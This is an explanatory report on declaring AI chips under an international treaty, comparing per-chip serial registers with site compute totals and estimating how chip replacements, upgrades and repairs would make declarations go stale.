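# Declaring AI chips by serial number or by total compute when hardware keeps changing

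## What a state would declare and what the declaration is for

States that agree to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would have to tell each other what computing hardware they hold. Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised processors, which are expensive and come from a small number of factories. That makes hardware easier to count than software or data, and most proposals for AI treaties start with hardware. A declaration is a state's report of its holdings to an inspectorate, which could be an international body or the other party's own inspectors.

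A state could declare its AI chips in two ways. A serial register lists every chip by a unique identifier, with its type and location. A compute total gives each site's peak computing capacity without identifying individual chips. No treaty yet requires either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The evidence on how either design would work therefore comes from draft texts, data-centre practice, and older agreements about warships and nuclear material.

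### Chips, boards and serial numbers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed or mainly used for training and running AI models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's A100 and H100, and AMD's MI250 as examples. He distinguishes them from gaming cards such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which have slower links to other chips. Link speed matters because developers run hundreds or thousands of chips on the same model for weeks or months.

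The H100 comes in two main versions. NVIDIA supplies the SXM version in servers of four or eight chips that share a board, while the PCIe version is a separate card that goes into a more ordinary server. Servers are mounted in racks in the halls of a site, and technicians can remove them fairly easily. Shavit relies on this when he suggests taking chips to a neutral place for inspection, so that no foreign inspector has to enter the data centre. It also makes it easier to take chips out for other reasons.

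Every NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU, the family to which the H100 belongs) has a serial number on a sticker, with a bar code beside it. An operator can also read the number through management software (NVIDIA, 2023). The number may identify the board rather than the chip, since NVIDIA's manual for its monitoring tool describes a "board serial number" and lists a separate identifier, the UUID. Shavit means a number that the manufacturer burns into the chip itself, which an inspector can check both digitally and by eye. A sticker is much easier to move than a number in silicon, so a treaty that said only "serial number" would leave an ambiguity that a cheat could exploit.

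### Measuring capacity

A compute total is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform each second. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. FLOP without the "/s" measures an amount of computing rather than a rate, like litres rather than litres per second. Most proposed limits on training are in FLOP, whereas a declaration of hardware capacity is in FLOP/s.

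A chip's listed rate depends on its version, the number format and whether the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. With sparsity, NVIDIA lists the H100 SXM at 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers, and the PCIe version at 1,513 for 16-bit. Without it, these figures fall by half, which gives the SXM version its usual 16-bit figure of 989 TFLOP/s. In another datasheet, NVIDIA (2023) also gives 3,958 for a board of four H100s working in a different number format. The same figure can thus describe one chip or four, and a state could make its declaration look better by choosing among published figures.

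Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make these choices in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, released in November 2025. Their unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100 SXM at 16-bit precision without sparsity, or 989 TFLOP/s. They chose operations per second because they think it matters more than a chip's other properties, including memory. They also see no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so instead of strictly defining an AI chip, they count anything that could train or run AI models by its speed.

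The draft gives the same capacity in a second measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP stays about the same, and a state can't change the figure much by choosing which of the two bit lengths to report.

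Anyone who reads one H100's TPP of 15,824 as a speed in TFLOP/s will count sixteen chips instead of one, because sixteen H100s have a combined speed of 16 × 989 = 15,824 TFLOP/s. The two numbers match only because the precision is 16 bits and the draft's threshold for monitoring happens to be 16 chips. The TPP of sixteen H100s is 253,184.

### One small fleet, declared both ways

Suppose a state has a building with three servers of eight H100 SXM chips each, and one server with four H100 PCIe cards. Its serial register would have 28 lines, of which these are a few (the identifiers are invented):

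| Identifier | Type | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 | H100 SXM | Hall A, server 1, position 1 |
| 0002 | H100 SXM | Hall A, server 1, position 2 |
| 0003 to 0024 | H100 SXM, one line each | Hall A, servers 1 to 3 |
| 0025 | H100 PCIe | Hall A, server 4, position 1 |
| 0026 to 0028 | H100 PCIe, one line each | Hall A, server 4 |

Under a compute-total declaration, the state would report only one figure for the same building, 26,760 TFLOP/s (24 × 989 + 4 × 756), or about 27.1 H100-equivalents.

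Suppose a technician replaces a dead SXM chip, listed on line 0001, with a spare of the same type. That line becomes a stale entry, a record that was true when the state made it but is now wrong because of an honest hardware change. The total is still right. If the owner later scraps the PCIe server and installs a four-chip SXM server, four more lines go stale and the four new chips have no line. The total rises by 932 TFLOP/s, or 3.5%, which is slightly less than the capacity of a single SXM H100. Nobody could tell from the total alone that four chips had been replaced.

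### What the declaration has to reveal

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says the main violation such a system should catch is possession of many advanced AI chips at undeclared locations. He also includes possession of chips that lack required design features, which matters only if the agreement requires such features. A state could commit the main violation by building chips in secret or by diversion, which means secretly moving declared chips to a place or use that the agreement doesn't monitor.

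The number of diverted chips matters because it determines how long a prohibited training run would take. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which their draft starts to monitor training. The same sixteen chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which the draft prohibits training. On the same assumptions, a thousand H100s would reach that level in under twelve days. An inspectorate can therefore tolerate losing track of one chip, or even ten, but not a thousand, so the errors in a declaration must be small compared with a diversion of that size.

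A declaration helps inspectors detect cheating by giving them something to compare with what they see. In nuclear accounting, the book inventory is what is recorded as being at a site, and the physical inventory is what inspectors find there. Any gap that remains after they account for known changes is the unexplained difference. Under a register, inspectors can make the comparison chip by chip, in both directions. Baker describes one kind of inspection in which the operator must produce chips from the list, and another in which inspectors count what is in the server rooms and check some of the identifiers to find unlisted chips. Under a compute total, they would have to work out the combined capacity of the hardware they find and check whether it matches the declared figure.

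Neither comparison helps with chips that were never recorded. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. Most existing chips would enter the system through declarations when the agreement starts. But the paper cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The paper takes this to mean that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

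Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection system for states without nuclear weapons. However, the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The first finding is encouraging for declarations by either serial number or total compute, although part of the reason for it may be that states that wanted to cheat used undeclared facilities instead.

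### Where the two designs come from

Shavit proposed a "chip owner directory". Governments would monitor the factories that make advanced chips, of which he counted fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023, and follow each chip through packaging and transport to its final owner. The directory would link the chip's unique identifier to that owner, and someone would have to update it whenever chips were resold or damaged. He wanted the list mainly for sampling. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips, and a matching serial number would show that the owner had not secretly sold the chip. A declaration of total compute would not allow this kind of sampling because it does not list individual chips.

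Baker's version, in an appendix to his study of nuclear verification, would require more reporting. States would tell an international organisation about the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their AI chips, and about the machines that make them. They could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, apart from a limited time in transit between them. Baker wanted to show that methods with a nuclear precedent could work, and he says the scheme is not a policy suggestion.

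The nearest precedent for declaring capacity comes from domestic regulation. As Ansari recounts, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting requirements for cloud providers with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and a networking speed of 100 Gbit/s. The computing threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes this as proof that governments can administer such reporting, but nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if the reporting party had a reason to lie, and a treaty has to plan for that possibility.

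The MIRI draft uses both total compute and serial numbers. Any group of co-located or networked chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of compute, or more memory than 16 H100s, must sit in a declared facility. The state submits a register of the chips in each facility, giving their location, type, quantity and interconnections, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and updates it on a fixed schedule. That qualifier presumably lets a state list chips without a usable identifier by type and quantity alone. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, because its parties provided inventories of their capital ships along with the tonnage. They admit that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not currently exist.

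Researchers clearly favour the register. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI models and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven. The exception is a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, though according to Ansari it also includes a global registry of serialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue of policies has no separate category for declaring total capacity, so the compute total has had much less scrutiny than the register.

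Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 hardware mechanisms. He rates physical inspection as deployable now and chip registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering effort but no fundamental research. That seems fair for building a registry. Keeping one correct while technicians swap chips every day is a separate problem, and its difficulty depends on how many chips they swap.

### The example site

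A hypothetical site holds 100,000 H100 SXM chips in 12,500 servers of eight. NVIDIA rates each chip at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw 70 megawatts. The site's serial register has 100,000 lines, and its compute total is 98.9 million TFLOP/s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think that data centres larger than this are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw. The example site is right at that threshold, so the other party would very likely know that it exists, but could not see from outside whether all the chips are still there.

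Each year the operator replaces 5% of the chips because of faults, using chips of the same type. The 5% is a round assumption, to be compared with measured failure rates. It comes to 5,000 chips a year, or about 14 a day. If nobody updates the declarations for a year, the register will list about 5,000 chips that have been removed and omit about 5,000 replacements, while the compute total will still be correct. The thousand chips that could complete a prohibited training run in under twelve days are 1% of the site's chips, about as many as the operator ordinarily removes in ten weeks.

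## How much hardware changes at an AI data centre

Operators publish far more about failures than about replacements, so readers can't simply look up whether 5% a year is realistic for the example site. Converted to yearly rates, published figures for failures and replacements range from under 1% of chips to over 700%. The range is this wide because the studies count different things, most of which would never change a declaration. Differences in hardware quality could not account for it.

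### Errors, interruptions, outages and replacements

When something goes wrong in or around an NVIDIA GPU, the driver (the software that controls the GPU) logs a numbered error code called an XID. XID 48 is a memory error that the chip cannot correct, while XID 31 is a failed attempt to use memory, which may be just a bug in someone's program.

An interruption means that a job stops running. In a large training run the chips exchange results at every step, so one faulty chip or cable can halt thousands of them, and the run has to restart from its last saved copy. A chip is out of service when the operator stops giving it work, usually along with the other chips in its server. In a replacement, a technician removes the chip and installs another.

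Errors and interruptions don't change a serial register or a compute total. A replacement makes at least one line of the register out of date. An out-of-service chip affects neither declaration while it stays in its rack, unless the agreement counts only working chips. It starts to matter when a technician takes it to a repair bench or ships it to the manufacturer.

On 6 November 2024, an H100 in a server at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, had an uncorrectable memory error, and the job running on it failed 11 seconds later. The server took no new work for about 19 hours, until staff had reset the GPU. Five days later, another memory error on the server caused another job to fail, and a reboot brought the server back in two minutes. The log then held two errors, two interruptions and two outages, but neither recovery had involved a new chip.

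### Six replacements at Delta

The clearest public figures on replacement also come from Delta. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days from October 2022 and 608 H100s for 146 days from October 2024. The researchers extracted error codes from the system logs and merged identical messages from the same GPU within five seconds, so that one fault wasn't counted hundreds of times.

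That left 14,821 errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s. Over the same periods, the operator replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults. That is roughly one replacement for every 3,700 errors on the A100s and every 900 on the H100s.

Part of the reason is that XID 31, which a software bug can trigger, made up 95% of the H100 errors. Another reason is that these chips can repair themselves to some extent. An H100 has spare rows of memory. After an uncorrectable error, the driver marks the bad row, and at the next reset the chip replaces it with a spare. If no spare is left, the chip can isolate the faulty section and end only the program that was using it. Cui and colleagues found that these mechanisms dealt with 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s. Staff replace a GPU when switching rows repeatedly fails.

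To compare these counts with the example site, we need a yearly rate:

annual replacement rate = replacements ÷ (chips × days ÷ 365)

This gives annual replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100s (4 ÷ 1,099) and 0.82% for the H100s (2 ÷ 243). The H100 rate is based on only two replacements. If chips fail independently, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3%, which is entirely below the 5% assumed for the example site.

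Delta probably wears out its chips more slowly than a commercial training site would. Its H100s were busy only 41% of the time on average, and liquid cooling kept them at a mean of 37°C. They also differ from the SXM version because NVIDIA packages each one with a CPU in a single module. The final version of the study, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), warns that this difference may affect the chips' reliability.

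The count also leaves out the period when staff were still testing the machine. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) included this test phase, which began in January 2022. Most of the double-bit memory errors and failed row repairs happened then. The double-bit errors affected six of 848 GPUs and the failed repairs affected four, possibly including some of the same ones. Staff likely replaced these GPUs, according to the paper. Six of 848 is 0.7%, about the share that would be replaced in a full year at the later H100 rate. A new site should therefore expect a burst of replacements when it opens, and an inspectorate that treated the first few months as typical would expect too many replacements afterwards.

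In the earlier version, Cui and colleagues also projected that operators would need 5–20% more GPUs than a job uses, to cope with failures. This range can help estimate how many spares a site might hold, but not how many chips it replaces. They simulated a month-long training job on 800 GPUs, with a 1% chance per hour that each GPU would fail. With a recovery time of 40 minutes, the job needed 160 extra GPUs, or 20%. With five minutes, it needed 5%. The chips failed equally often in both cases, so the percentage depends heavily on how fast the operator gets a failed machine running again. If every simulated failure had required a new chip, the operator would have replaced the whole fleet about seven times in that month. Later versions of the study project that a 5% margin is needed to keep a job available 99.9% of the time.

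### What Meta's figures measure

The largest study, Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024), covers 11 months of data from two clusters, RSC-1 with about 16,000 A100s and RSC-2 with about 8,000. For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, it counts a failure when a server failed while running the job, or when the job failed around the time of a serious hardware or system alarm. RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and RSC-2 had 2.34.

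Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each, like those at the example site. At the same rates, that site's 12,500 servers would have 81 or 29 interruptions a day. Many of these would not involve a GPU, because network links and file systems were among the biggest causes at Meta.

The failure rate also varied on RSC-1, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and in summer 2024 a few servers with bad network links pushed the rate up on both clusters. The rate also tended to rise when staff added a new automatic check, because the check caught faults that had probably been there before. A jump in reported failures is therefore weak evidence that chips are wearing out.

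Kokolis and colleagues report that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1 as on RSC-2, and suspect that RSC-1's workloads were harder on the chips. They don't give the absolute numbers, though Meta must have them. The two clusters differ this much despite having the same owner and basic design, so a treaty that assumed one normal replacement rate for every site would be badly wrong about some of them.

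Meta's staff also searched for servers that kept causing jobs to fail although the usual checks and repairs had missed the cause. They found 40 across the two clusters, or 1.2% of the servers in RSC-1 and 1.7% of those in RSC-2. The GPU was the root cause in 28% of cases, followed by main memory at 21% and the connections inside the server at 15%. Most of these servers therefore had working GPUs, and if an operator sends one away to have a faulty memory module repaired, eight working AI chips go with it.

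Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to both Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). At the same rate per chip, the example site would have about 47 a day, which is between the rates of the two research clusters. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* attributes 30% of the interruptions to failures of GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, and another 17% to GPU memory.

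Together these account for about 197 interruptions. If each had destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost 1.2% of its H100s in 54 days, or 8.1% a year. The true replacement rate was probably much lower. At Delta, the H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors, and the operator replaced only two chips. The 8.1% excludes chips that staff removed without interrupting the run, but there would have to be many of them to bring the true rate up to 8.1%.

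### Newer clusters

More recent reports have the same gap. Lablup, which makes cluster management software, studied 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips between August and December 2025. In 55 days the cluster had 17 failure events, ten of them with XID codes. If each of those ten had led to a replacement, 13% of the chips would be replaced a year. But the remedies Lablup lists for these codes are resetting the GPU, rebooting the server or restarting the program, and none involves replacing the chip.

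A server taken out of a training run could still be working in the same rack as before. Staff often gave slow servers small jobs so that the scheduler wouldn't pick them for the training run. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. That would be 24–60% a year, though a failed fan and a dead GPU could both count as a hardware failure. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says the daily failure rate on one cluster of thousands of GPUs fell from 2% to 0.1%, or from 730% to 37% a year, after engineers worked on recurring problems such as memory errors. The higher rate must include failures that didn't lead to a chip being replaced.

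Vendor repairs can keep chips out of service long after the job has resumed. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that ran large training jobs on 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators from March to August 2025. By July, software resolved 98% of the platform's hardware-failure incidents without human help, but the time to repair a server still depended mainly on the outside company that serviced the accelerators. The repair matters more than the incident for a declaration, because a chip might leave the building when it is repaired.

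Scaling these rates to 100,000 chips gives a rough idea of how far apart the four kinds of event are:

| What happens | Where the rate comes from | At the example site |
|---|---|---|
| GPU errors in the log | Delta | 185,000 to 333,000 in 90 days |
| Interruptions of large jobs | Meta's research clusters and Llama 3 | 2,600 to 7,300 in 90 days |
| Chips out of service | Delta | 600 to 700 at any moment |
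| Chips replaced | Delta | 90 to 200 in 90 days |

The row for chips out of service assumes chips are unavailable as often as Delta's servers, which were down 0.6–0.7% of the time. Most of those outages end with a reset, so the chips usually stay in their racks.

### The example site at three rates

Suppose the example site removes 1%, 5% or 9% of its chips a year because of faults, and replaces each with another H100. All three rates are assumptions. The number of removals over 90 days is:

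removals = 100,000 × annual rate × 90 ÷ 365

| Assumed annual rate | Removals per day | Removals in 90 days | Days until 1,000 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 247 | 365 |
| 5% | 13.7 | 1,233 | 73 |
| 9% | 24.7 | 2,219 | 41 |

The lowest rate fits Delta, where the best estimates were 0.36% and 0.82%. The highest is slightly above what Llama 3 would imply if every interruption from a GPU, NVLink or GPU memory had permanently disabled a chip. No published count of replacements directly supports 5%. It would fit Llama 3 if technicians had replaced a chip after about six in ten of those interruptions, which seems high given how rarely Delta's operator replaced chips. The 5% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, but it is still reasonable to design for, since a declaration system that can handle 14 removals a day can also handle three.

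Uncertainty about a site's true failure rate would be a bigger problem for an inspectorate than random variation. If the rate is 5% and chips fail independently, the number of failures in 90 days will be within about 70 of 1,233 in 95% of quarters. A 9% rate would produce 1,972 more failures over the same period than a 1% rate, nearly twice the thousand chips that would be enough for a quick prohibited training run. Not knowing which rate is right would give a state room to report false failures. The 70-chip range is somewhat too narrow, because failures do cluster. A bad production batch or a cooling fault can take out many chips in a week. But an inspectorate could learn a site's normal rate from a year or two of records, and would then have a much better idea of what counts as unusual.

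The rates hold only if technicians replace chips one at a time. If they swapped a whole eight-chip server whenever one chip failed, they would move up to 9,864 chips in 90 days for the 1,233 faults at the 5% rate, and most of those chips would still work. Kokolis and colleagues expect this to get worse because systems such as NVIDIA's GB200 are repaired by the rack instead of by the server. A rack in the NVL72 version holds 72 GPUs. The number of chips moved could therefore rise several times over even if no more chips failed.

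Spares add to the number of chips on site. Lablup's cluster kept three spare servers for the 60 in use, and the same ratio would give the example site another 5,000 chips.

### Upgrades, sales and moves

Planned changes involve many more chips at once than replacements after failures. Meta built a cluster of 16,000 A100s and within two years, in March 2024, announced two more with 24,000 GPUs each. At Delta, adding 608 H100s to the 448 A100s more than doubled the number of chips in the study. At the replacement rate seen there so far, it would take over a century to replace that many H100s because of failures.

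In both cases the owner added chips and kept the old ones. Meta's A100 clusters were still running jobs in the summer of 2024, after Meta had announced its new clusters, and Delta ran its two generations side by side. An addition is the simplest bulk change to declare, because the owner adds new entries and the existing ones stay correct. An owner that clears out a hall to make room for new chips must also account for everything it removes.

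Suppose the example site has four halls of 25,000 chips each, and the operator refits one hall with a newer model. That project removes as many chips as five years of failures at the 5% rate, or 25 years at 1%. Unlike a like-for-like repair, it also changes the site's capacity. If the owner replaced its chips on a five-year depreciation schedule, it would remove an average of 20,000 a year, four times the number removed because of failures at the 5% rate. Those removals might all come in a handful of projects.

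Resale and redeployment also move many chips at once. If the operator sold 625 servers to another company, 5,000 chips would leave in one transaction, as many as fail in a year at the 5% rate. If it moved the same servers to another of its own data centres, each site's declaration would change by 5,000 chips, and the chips would spend a few days on a truck between sites. These chips would still work, so a buyer could start training on them as soon as they were plugged in, whereas a chip removed for a fault may never work again.

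Over five years at the 5% rate, the example site would lose 25,000 chips to faults, on unpredictable dates. If the operator refitted all four halls in that time, it would remove another 100,000 chips in four projects. The operator would know about each project months ahead, because it has to order the new hardware and arrange its installation. A state could therefore announce an upgrade or a sale before it happens, but could only report a failure afterwards.

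The error from one missing report would also vary widely in size. If a technician forgets to record a failed chip, the records are off by one. The earlier version of the Delta study lists 320 H100s, while the June 2025 version lists 608, a difference of 288. The operator may have installed more chips in the meantime, or Cui and colleagues may have corrected their description. Either explanation would be innocent. At Delta's replacement rate, unrecorded H100 failures would take more than 50 years to produce a gap that large.

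## Keeping a serial register current

A serial register has to record both planned upgrades and sudden failures, and its rules have to be simple enough for a technician to follow while dealing with a failed server in the middle of the night.

### What to record about each chip

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues asks for each chip's location, type, identifier and connections to other chips. That describes a site on one particular day. To follow a chip over time, the record also needs its status, the date of the last change, and the event that caused the change. After a technician at the example site replaces a dead chip, three lines might look like this (the identifiers are invented):

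| Identifier | Type | Site | Status | Date | Last event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | H100 SXM | Example site | In store, faulty | 3 March | Swapped out for 9001 |
| 9001 | H100 SXM | Example site | Installed | 3 March | Swapped in for 0001 |
| 0417 | H100 SXM | Example site | At repairer | 20 February | Repairer confirmed receipt |

The register lists each chip's location only by site, not by hall, server or position. A precise position helps an inspector find a chip, but it goes out of date whenever staff rearrange servers. The operator can keep positions in its own database and show them to inspectors when they arrive. If a technician replaces a dead chip with a spare from the storeroom and leaves the dead one there, two statuses change, but the site's list of identifiers is still correct.

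Adding new entries is also better than overwriting old ones, because the operator can then work out the current register from the log of events, and an inspector can trace the history of any line.

### What to write, event by event

The draft leaves most of the procedure open. These entries and deadlines are one way to fill it in:

| Event | What to write | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
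| Failure in place | Nothing until someone removes the chip | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Swap | Both identifiers, new statuses, reason | Technician | Same day |
| Repair and return | Departure, receipt, outcome, return | Operator and repairer | Notice before each shipment, receipt on arrival |
| Upgrade | Every chip that arrives or leaves | Operator | Notice 14 days ahead, confirmation on the day |
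| Transfer to another site | Departure, then arrival | Sending site, then receiving site | As for an upgrade |
| Resale | Buyer and new site | Seller, then buyer | As for an upgrade |
| Destruction | Method, witness, certificate number | Operator and inspector | Same day |

A chip that fails but stays in its server needs no new entry. When a technician swaps a chip, she scans the one that comes out and the one that goes in. If she replaces a whole server, eight chips come out and eight go in. She could scan the server's own number and let the database fill in the chips, but someone would still have to check that list against the hardware before the server left the building, in case a colleague had swapped one of the eight without recording it.

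Repairs are harder to record because two organisations have to report and the repairer may return a different chip. If it does, the site adds the replacement's identifier, and the old chip stays on the register under the repairer's name until the repairer passes it on or has it destroyed. Without that rule, the old chip would drop out of the records on the day its replacement arrived.

An upgrade involves far more chips, but the paperwork is easier. To refit one hall of the example site, the operator would remove 25,000 chips and install 25,000 new ones. The manufacturer can supply the new identifiers in a file, so nobody has to type them. The operator can scan each pallet of old chips as it is packed.

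When a chip moves between two sites, the sender changes its status to "in transit" and the receiver changes it to "installed" or "spare". If the sender forgets to update the status, both sites list the chip.

The draft has two gaps when chips are resold. First, its register has no field for the owner, so if a company sold its servers and the buyer left them in the same hall, none of the required information would change. The inspectorate should still learn of the sale, because another article bans sales it has not authorised. Second, the register covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so it would not include a buyer with two eight-chip servers, which is exactly at the limit. An operator that sold 5,000 chips in pairs of servers to about 313 small buyers would take them all off the register. The draft prohibits splitting clusters to evade the rules, but these could be ordinary sales.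 If the final register entry named the buyer, the inspectorate would at least know where the chips went.

When an operator destroys a chip, it should mark the chip's entry in the register as closed and keep the entry on file. If the same identifier later turns up on a working chip, the inspectorate will know something is wrong. The register also needs a status for chips lost to theft or fire, because the draft treats a broken chip as functional until someone certifies its destruction, and nobody can certify that for a chip they can't find.

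### Could an operator comply with the MIRI draft?

Under Article V, paragraph 5 of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each state submits its first register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and an updated one at least every 90 days. Paragraph 6 requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate, must approve the transfer before it goes ahead, and inspectors may watch. Under paragraph 7, broken, defective and surplus chips count as functional until the inspectorate has coordinated the certification of their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell parts from them without express permission.

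The draft doesn't define "transfer", so it's unclear whether a same-day swap complies. If the term covers any movement of a chip, the operator would have to give 14 days' notice before replacing a failed one. Because the operator can't predict failures, at 13.7 a day the example site would always have about 192 dead chips waiting in their servers. If the operator had to stop the whole server each time, about 1,500 chips would be idle, or 1.5% of the site.

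A transfer more plausibly means a move between sites or owners, since paragraph 6 goes on to discuss routing, custody, and sending and receiving parties. On that reading, a same-day swap would comply if the spare was already on site and on the register. The register would have to include spares anyway, because the draft's definition of a cluster covers chips in the same place even if they are not connected. The treaty should state that moving chips within a declared site is not a transfer.

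Sending a chip back to the vendor is a planned transfer on either reading. It doesn't qualify for the draft's emergency exception, which is for safety or security reasons. So the operator gives notice, waits 14 days, and ships the chip if the inspectorate has approved. The inspectorate is presumed to approve transfers within and between member states, but it has no deadline for deciding. If the repairer is in a country outside the treaty, the inspectorate is presumed to refuse.

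The delay is tolerable because a spare has already replaced the failed chip. Requiring two weeks' notice before a chip leaves and another two before it returns would add 28 days to each repair, so the site would need about 384 more spares. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the extra spares would cost about $12 million, or 0.4% of the value of the site's chips. The approvals are more of a nuisance, because if the operator shipped each chip separately, the inspectorate would have to approve 5,000 outgoing and 5,000 incoming transfers a year for this one site.

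The example site alone would send the repairer more than 16 chips within two days, so the repairer's workshop would become a declared facility open to inspection. The repairer would also need express permission to mend one board with parts from another, which is an obvious way to make repairs.

A standing approval for repairs would fix most of this. The inspectorate would approve the route from a site to a declared repairer once, along with the repairer's use of salvaged parts. The operator would send one notice a week, 48 hours before the shipment, listing the identifiers of all the chips being shipped. The repairer would confirm receipt of each chip. Within 90 days, it would have to return the chip, account for its replacement, or have it destroyed under supervision.

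A weekly limit would stop operators from using this route to empty a hall. The example site would send 96 chips in an average week, and if chips fail independently, it would almost never need to send more than a limit of 125. Any shipment above the limit would need the usual 14 days' notice. The inspectorate should base the limit on each site's repair history, because a limit that suits a site with many failures would be far higher than a more reliable site needs.

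Adding such a rule would probably not require reopening the draft treaty, because Article III lets the technical body propose changes to safeguard protocols. Any member of the Executive Council, which initially means the United States or China, can veto those changes.

Paragraph 7 is justifiably strict, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is dead, and a chip with bad memory may be repairable. But the rule also makes scrap pile up. If the example site repaired nothing and an inspector came every 90 days to supervise destruction, about 1,233 dead chips would accumulate between visits. If nobody came for a year, the register would have 105,000 lines for a site with 100,000 working chips.

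### How much work, and how many stale entries

The example site removes 5,000 chips and adds 5,000 each year, so its staff would make about 27 changes a day to the register. Assuming each change takes two minutes, that is 333 hours a year. If every dead chip also went to a repairer, staff would make four more entries for each one, recording its departure, receipt, outcome and return. The total would then be 30,000 entries and 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one person's job. Scanning chips in batches would reduce this considerably. Creating the first register is a bigger one-off task, since staff would have to record 833 chips a day to finish within the draft's 120 days.

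How often staff send these entries to the inspectorate determines how many are stale:

stale entries = removals per day × days since the last update

Midway through a 90-day interval, 13.7 × 45 = 616 entries are stale, or 0.6% of the register. Each lists a chip that has left the site, and about 616 chips on site have no entry. This assumes that dead chips leave the site and new ones arrive, with nothing reported in between. If the site removed 1% of its chips a year, 123 entries would be stale at the midpoint. At 9%, 1,110 would be stale.

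| When the operator reports | Average stale entries | Most stale entries |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 616 | 1,233 |
| Every week | 48 | 96 |
| Every day | 7 | 14 |

Daily reporting is therefore far better than the draft's minimum, and it adds little work because the operator has to log its swaps anyway. The draft's transfer notices would also help, because the inspectorate could use them to update its copy of the register as chips were due to leave or arrive, without waiting for the next full version. But a notice of a planned transfer is not evidence that the transfer took place. The draft has the inspectorate verify emergency transfers afterwards, and it should require confirmation of ordinary ones too.

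Prompt reports matter even more for planned changes. If the operator refitted a hall just after a quarterly update and reported nothing until the next one, a quarter of the register would be wrong for almost three months.

### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material, and they rely on accounts the states keep. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) sets out the procedure.

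The state and the agency divide the state's facilities into accounting areas. Most facilities are a single area, though a large plant may have several. The state reports what each area holds at the start. After that, it reports material that enters or leaves an area, but not movements within it. The example site could work the same way. If the whole site were one area, staff could move chips between halls without reporting it. If each of the four halls were an area, they would have to report those moves, but a discrepancy would be narrowed to 25,000 chips instead of 100,000.

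When nuclear material enters or leaves an area, the state must send an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of that month. A change on the first day of a month can therefore go unreported for about two months. If the example site always reported at the deadline, between 411 and 822 entries would be stale, with an average of 616. The draft's 90-day updates give the same average, so the nuclear rules on timing would be no improvement.

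The reports keep the book inventory up to date:

book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

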